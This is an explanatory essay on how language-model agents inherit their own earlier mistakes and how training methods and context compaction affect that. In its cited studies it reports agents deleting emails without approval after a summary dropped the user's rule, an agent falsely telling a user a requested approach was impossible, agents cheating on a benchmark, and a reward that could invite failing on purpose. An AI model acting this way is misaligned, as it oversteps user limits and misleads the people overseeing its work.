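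None of these scores measures whether the student became less sensitive to its own mistakes. There is reason to doubt that it did, because the teacher also conditions on those mistakes. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student was asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly by itself, heavily penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

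So the teacher's scores discourage the student from making the error, but don't necessarily teach it to recover. If the student has written a wrong total of £93 and the next receipt is for £30, a teacher that simply adds will favour £123, and only one that goes back to the earlier receipts will favour a correction. Large models that answer without thinking may be poor teachers of recovery, since self-conditioning increased with model size in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) acknowledges that the student's context can be noisy, and adds training on the teacher's own solutions in a clean context. These solutions give the student reliable targets, but in contexts it might not reach by itself.

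A student also learns little about tokens it rarely writes. If it never writes "that total was wrong", the teacher cannot reward those words. Thinking Machines therefore starts with a student already trained to imitate a teacher's text, so that it can produce more of the useful tokens.

### Rewarding the whole output

Reinforcement learning needs no expert, only a way to score the result. The model writes a complete output, a program scores it, and training changes the weights in the direction

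$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the change that would make token $t$ more likely, and $A_t$ sets the size of that change, reversing it if $A_t$ is negative. In on-policy distillation, $A_t$ is the teacher's score $r_t$ for that token. In the simplest reinforcement learning, it is the reward for the whole output minus the average reward, so training makes every token in an above-average output more likely, including the bad ones. Over many samples, the bad tokens should become less likely because they also occur in worse outputs.

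In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train text generators on their own outputs, with an overlap score such as BLEU or ROUGE as the reward. Starting from a random model failed because, with about 10,000 possible words at each position, the model almost never wrote anything worth rewarding. They therefore began with teacher forcing, then used reinforcement learning for only the last two or three words of each sentence. They extended it to earlier words in stages until it covered the whole sentence, and called the method MIXER.

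| Task | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning photographs (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER did best on all three tasks, but it both trained the model on its own prefixes and optimised the same score that the test used. On headlines, the MIXER model trained for ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, while the teacher-forced model scored 8.16 and a MIXER model trained for BLEU scored 9.32. Much of the gain must have come from fitting the score, because if training on its own prefixes had improved the model's writing in general, its BLEU score should not have fallen below that of teacher forcing.

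Video generation has the same problem in a visible form. An autoregressive video model generates each new stretch of frames from the frames before it. In training, those earlier frames can come from real footage, but in use, the model generated them itself. If colours fade or faces blur a little with each stretch, a researcher can plot the drift by measuring the same property at second 5 and second 60, without deciding whether a step was "correct". One remedy is to have the model generate a whole clip from its own frames during training, then score the clip on how closely it resembles real footage. This avoids the mismatched targets of scheduled sampling because the score doesn't require any particular next frame.

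Generated video can drift in more than appearance. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges. It also warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures but be unreliable as a simulator if it loses track of hidden objects or of cause and effect. As with ROUGE, training removes the drift that the score can detect, but a clip could pass every test of sharpness and colour after a minute even though a cup behind a curtain has disappeared.

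### Learning to correct a first attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) directly trained a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to recover from its own errors. The model attempted each maths problem twice. After the first attempt, it received a fixed instruction that there might be an error and that it should correct it if so. It was not told whether its first answer was right.

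The researchers first tried ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions from the original model. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own, which contained different mistakes. Similarly, in programming, the fine-tuned model repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% before fine-tuning, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points when it revised its own programs.

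Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solves that problem but creates another. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second attempt in the usual way, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model had mostly stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, giving the right answer first and keeping it earns the same reward as correcting a wrong one, and seems easier to learn.

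Their method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. It first rewards good second attempts while holding first attempts close to those of the original model, so that there is something left to correct. It then trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. Counting the rewards for both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, while two right answers earn only 2. In principle a model could learn to fail first on purpose, but first attempts improved:

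| Model | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on recorded pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and after SCoRe it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The trained model still failed to correct about six in seven of its wrong answers. Results for programming were better. Second attempts raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and the share of programs that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. SCoRe is therefore good evidence that models can learn to correct themselves, at least when an instruction prompts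 them to look for an error. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so an agent's fiftieth revision is well outside what they tested.

### Training on planted mistakes

A simpler approach is to plant wrong answers in the training prompts and reward the model for answering correctly anyway. Nam and colleagues tried this as a remedy for what they call pigeonholing, the undesirable change in a model's answers when its context contains a bad suggestion or an earlier bad answer. Pigeonholing includes loss of variety as well as copied errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts at an open-ended question, but only about 8 when its history contained the same reply five times. Multiple-choice answers also became more uniform, which makes a pigeonholed model look more certain even though its accuracy has fallen.

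They trained three small models on one set of logical or social questions and tested each on that set and two others. The table shows average accuracy when the context contained three planted wrong answers. "Ordinary" reinforcement learning used the same questions without planted errors.

| Model and questions | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
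| Gemma 2 2B, logical | 22.2% | 28.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, social | 15.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical | 40.2% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, social | 42.5% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, logical | 58.8% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, social | 45.8% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

The gains on social questions were large and carried over to question sets the models had not trained on. On logical questions, Qwen3-4B gained nothing. It already answered 95% of its training questions correctly despite the planted errors, so it had little to learn from them. But on harder science questions, planted errors cut its accuracy from 41% to 17%, and after training it was still only 18%. Training on questions where the model already resisted planted errors evidently didn't help it resist them on harder questions.

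The benefit mostly disappeared when the mistakes were the model's own. After three attempts at the 198 science questions, both Qwen models scored one percentage point (two questions) higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and Gemma scored eight points higher. On a set of social questions, the gains ranged from zero to two points. Nam and colleagues explain that their training restores the ability a model has without the bad context, whereas correcting its own mistake often requires the model to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

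If training always plants errors in the earlier answers, a model may also learn never to repeat an earlier answer. This would earn reward in training but hurt an agent whose earlier work is mostly right. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of harm when they fine-tuned a model to discard failed drafts.

### Whether reinforcement learning removes the problem

The best evidence that training models on their own outputs helps them resist earlier errors comes from the running-sum experiment, in which Qwen3's thinking models resisted wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as one possible reason. But a single failed draft still misled Qwen3-32B on AIME problems, so its training did not make it resistant to errors in general.

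Ordinary reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a school science question, Qwen2.5-3B was right 71.6% of the time before the ordinary training by Nam and colleagues and 14.4% afterwards. The other two models improved slightly or moderately, so the training doesn't always have this effect, but it didn't reward models for resisting bad suggestions. Kumar and colleagues saw a milder case when they trained Gemini on single answers only, which gave it no chance to learn to handle its own earlier answers. Its first attempts were right 61.8% of the time, the highest of any version, but its second attempts scored 2.4 points lower than its first.

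Coverage can also shrink as training succeeds, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gets less practice at recovering from them. DAgger guards against this by keeping the data from every earlier round, including those in which the learner did badly. Standard reinforcement learning trains on fresh runs and discards old ones. Kumar and colleagues sometimes added the original model's first attempts back into training and found that this could help substantially.

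Long runs also make it harder to decide which steps deserve credit. A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit of information, however many steps the run took. In GRPO, a common method for training agents, the model attempts the same task several times and learns from the difference between better and worse runs. If all the runs fail, there is no difference to learn from. Suppose a task has 400 steps, a single error causes failure, and the agent gets 99% of steps right. The agent succeeds in about 1.8% of runs, so every run in a group of eight fails 87% of the time.

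Developers can choose tasks that preserve GRPO's training signal. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) compares a DAgger-style method with GRPO and on-policy distillation on real software tasks. Its GRPO agent trains on 293 moderately difficult tasks, chosen so that groups of runs contain both successes and failures. This selection excludes tasks that the agent nearly always fails, which probably include the longest ones. A teacher's score for every token, or an expert who takes over halfway, gives feedback even on a run that fails.

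Rewarding an agent for the final result may also reinforce bad habits. Suppose a coding agent retries the same failing edit nine times and then succeeds with a different one. The run passes its tests, so training makes all its steps more likely, including the nine useless retries. If runs that change approach sooner succeed more often, training should favor them over many samples. But if both kinds of run succeed equally often, a pass-or-fail reward does not favor the quicker one. The model that learned to keep its first answer shows that this kind of persistence can survive training, though in that case accuracy still rose. Penalizing wasted steps would help but might discourage the agent from checking its work.

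The computation required limits how far developers can extend the coverage. Generating one 5,000-step run takes at least as much computation as generating a hundred 50-step runs, and it yields one result instead of a hundred. Training therefore tends to favour shorter tasks, and models are trained least on the histories where drift would matter most, those with thousands of steps and several rounds of compaction.

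## Changing what the agent rereads

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and change what the harness shows it. A model that never reads a history of thousands of steps doesn't need training on one. But each way of editing the history can remove or disturb something the agent needs.

| Method | Effect it targets | What the agent may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop old turns | Self-conditioning, copied mistakes, long contexts | Facts and decisions that appear only there |
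| Remove old reasoning | Faulty reasoning that carries into later turns | Intermediate results and unstated plans |
| Restart from a clean state | Contextual drag | The record of what has already failed |
| Repeat a reminder | Lost instructions and miscounts | Nothing directly, but extra text can disrupt other work |
| Summarise | Long contexts | Rules, doubts and supporting evidence |
| Keep state in files or code | Loss of facts when the context shrinks | Anything that nobody saved |

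### Dropping the model's replies

Huang and colleagues tested how much of its own past a chatbot needs. Using real conversations from two public collections, they had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the user's later messages with either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better and which stayed closer to the topic.

- With a one-sentence summary in place of each earlier reply, answers were often as good as with the full history, or better, using about an eighth of the context.
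- With only the latest exchange, they were often as good.
- With the user's messages but none of the replies, quality fell slightly, but answers stayed about as close to the topic.
- With no history at all, answers were much worse.

Many user messages need little conversation history, and a language model classed 36.4% of them as answerable on their own. Old replies also caused errors. In one case, a model carried a distance setting from UMAP code into t-SNE code. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged problems of this kind in 104 of 729 turns by GPT-5.2. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to an earlier reply despite a new instruction.

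These results depend on language models to judge the answers. GPT-5's verdicts matched human ratings at least 90% of the time, but they depended partly on which parts of the chat its prompt included. When the prompt included only the user's messages, answers written without the old replies often did about as well as those written with them. A judge's preference also doesn't show that an answer is correct. In these chats, the user's messages often contained most of the task, whereas an agent's file names, test results and decisions may appear only in its own turns.

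Dropping replies is therefore most likely to help when each request stands alone or the user's messages contain everything the model needs. The treasurer's agent can work without its old totals because the receipts are in the treasurer's messages. Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to drop the replies. The model then kept over 99% of its full-history performance but used 87% of the tokens, a much smaller reduction than the summaries achieved.

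### Removing reasoning or starting again

Sometimes an agent's own words keep it on course. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding session in which Qwen3.8-27B worked out how to do exactly what the user had asked, but stated its decision only in its reasoning. The harness compacted the history before the model built anything. The model then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

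Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. With no compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They also tried three compaction methods, with 35 runs each. Their method keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible replies word for word, and drops reasoning and tool outputs. The agent kept to its plan about twice as often with this method as with an ordinary summary or a rival tool. The agent could search its old reasoning, but the advantage remained when they blocked these searches. It could apparently recover much of the plan from the replies and actions that followed the decision. The evidence comes from a single session, which they picked because the agent had changed course in it, and they were testing their own method.

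How much removing reasoning hurts performance also varies between models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers. When the harness deleted old reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. The test used only three papers. Removing reasoning is safest when the visible record contains every value the next step needs, as it does in the running sum but not in the MD5 task.

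Restarting removes the failed attempt from the context as well. This should help most when an agent retries a problem it has just failed, since seeing a failed draft makes new attempts more like it. The harness must also undo the attempt's changes to files, or the agent will find the same bad code there. The agent may repeat the same approach unless it has a short note about what failed.

Deleting a model's earlier errors may not help when it gives up for a reason other than following them. *Lost in Context* finds that reasoning models sometimes abandon problems they can solve, partly because they poorly estimate how many tokens the task will take.

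### Repeating a reminder

In Serval's ledger test, Qwen3-8B had to number each entry. Partway through, Serval raised the number in the model's latest line by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 entries later. Serval then repeated the runs with an exact reminder ("last valid counter = N") before each later message. The model returned to the right count within two entries in all 20 runs.

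Other added text caused errors, even when it was relevant to the task. The counter made no errors in 8,000 entries without added text, but it failed in all 20 runs when an irrelevant passage came before every message. It also failed in every run when the added text was a list of the codes already seen, although the list cut errors in spotting duplicates to about a quarter on one machine. When Serval repeated the rules of the task before each entry, the counter failed in six of eight runs, and the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 entries in all eight.

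Serval's last test ran for 200 entries and combined the irrelevant passage with a reminder. The counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the passage alone, in 19 with neutral text of the reminder's length added, and in none with the exact reminder before each message. When the reminder was given only once, after the first error, just four of the 15 runs that received it stayed correct to the end.

This result comes from one author's test of one small model without extended thinking, on a task that required the model to carry the previous number forward. Serval also supplied the right count, and a real harness would need its own source for it. That is easy for the treasurer's agent, because a few lines of code can count the receipts. Short reminders are likely to help when code or a person can supply the exact value or instruction. A reminder that the model writes from its own history would repeat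 the wrong number.

### What summaries leave out

*Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems now compact routinely, well before the context window is full. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that clearing old tool results, a milder measure than compaction, improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29%. They also note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model on runs that include the model's own summaries. *T1* (2026), on training agents for command-line work, describes a run in which a mismatched length setting made 98.3% of full summaries fail, so the harness kept only a fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

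A summary can also leave out a prohibition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, the user told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries had kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13, but not to zero.

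Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into three kinds of long conversation, and summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Over 90% survived when a small model read only the user's messages and copied any constraints into a separate list, which the harness attached to each summary. The agent's own output never enters the list, so a bad summary can't corrupt it.

Losses were smaller in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions from 44 sessions and found that 81% survived the next summary. These instructions belonged to the work at hand, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into long, largely unrelated histories. The two studies also used different summarising models. In the coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the descriptions of what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often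 infer a missing feature request from half-finished code, but not which files the user had placed off limits.

Losses can add up when each summary replaces the last. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing software, the first summary dropped about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and the tenth dropped about two. Some of that rise may come from the mix of models, because only runs with frequent compaction reach a tenth summary, and the GPT models compacted often and dropped the most rules. The cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not start it. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), 91% of 20 project decisions survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. When a decision disappeared, the project tended to revert to a common default, such as three retries instead of the seven the team had chosen.

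These effects may not show up in a benchmark score. When Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, because the goal was fixed and the agents' progress was saved on disk.

### Guesses that become facts

A summary can also make an error harder to correct. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models summarise the history in about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. It could take only as many further actions as the original run had, so this limit probably explains some of the failures.

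In one task, the agent had to identify a school with a Latin name, formed by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Before compaction, it had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which fits only partly because Emmanuel is a Hebrew name. Three of the twelve summaries presented this school as the answer. After reading one of these, the agent made a brief check, declared every detail confirmed, and submitted a wrong answer within two rounds. Summaries that recorded the doubt led to longer searches, but most of these ended at another wrong school. Only two summaries led to the right answer. Both had left other possibilities open, though in one case the agent succeeded by finding a web page that reproduced the question. All twelve summaries also presented a gold-rush town as part of the task, although the agent had introduced that idea in its own searches.

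*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) examines what happens when someone points out an error after compaction. In one example, seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each cost $46, but the model had accepted a false claim that the pens came to $27 and calculated a total of $55. If the summary kept only that total, the model could not correct it when told the pen figure was wrong, because it no longer had the prices. Four of the eight models tested tended to repeat the wrong total, though they declined to answer when their memory was empty. The other four declined in both cases, but when they had to fill in a required field and could not decline, they entered the inherited wrong value 72% to 100% of the time.

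The model could recover when given a summary of the same length that kept the prices and dropped the total, but not when filler was added to the bad summary. With a model instructed to write summaries that could be recovered from in this way, recovery occurred in 49% to 88% of cases where the writer was weak. For the treasurer, "receipts: 40, 25, 18" is therefore a better summary than "total £93", even though the receipts must be added again. This method works only when the source is short enough to keep and the summariser can identify it.

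Further summaries are unlikely to fix the problem. *KEEPER* (2026) describes false claims that persist as a model repeatedly rewrites its memory. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that keeping the original text at least makes correction possible. Woolford and Suzuki report that after compaction, Claude Code warns the model that its summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. In their experiment, the agent kept to its plan somewhat less often without a similar notice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

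### Keeping state in files and code

In Chen and colleagues' coding tasks, the agent succeeded 64% of the time when they compacted its context a quarter of the way through, and 86% when they compacted it three quarters of the way through. In web searches, success fell from 53% to 35% between the same two points. The coding agent's progress was saved in its files, while the search agent's evidence was only in its context. Even with no history and no summary, the coding agent finished 72% of tasks when it started from the files saved at the three-quarter mark, compared with 16% from the original files.

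If an agent can look things up again, deleting old turns from its context may be enough. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated phone and office apps whose data the agent could query at any time (*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*). At moderate context limits, dropping the oldest turns worked as well as summarising or slightly better. Summarising was better only at the tightest limit, where its success rate was 72.8%, compared with 42.2% for dropping turns.

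Saving an agent's full history is not enough. Salle and colleagues had the harness write the history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model scored higher on PaperBench, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A store of the agent's own notes can also accumulate errors. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), such a store became 99% false without an attacker, because the agent kept writing new records in good faith from the false ones it had read. Files are most useful when they contain original data, or work that a program can test or recompute.

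### Outside checks and self-checks

Models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information, according to research cited in Chen and colleagues' survey of long tasks. Outside information can make self-checking more useful. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted records remained, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the bad record. When the system received feedback on the outcome and had up to five rounds to diagnose the fault, it recovered the right answer in 62% of 247 failures. Kwon's models, however, received an accurate correction and could not use it. An outside signal is therefore most likely to help if the agent can still access the original evidence.

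Developers can also test the summaries. At each compaction, Min and colleagues restored the same app state twice, once with the recent history intact and once with the summary in its place, and let the agent continue for up to five actions. Across 590 compactions, the agent's first action was blocked or failed about 11 percentage points more often with the summary than with the history. They then used such comparisons to choose better instructions for the summariser, which raised the agent's success rate on the app tasks. This check requires an environment that the harness can restore, so for the treasurer's agent it would have to run on copies of the accounts.
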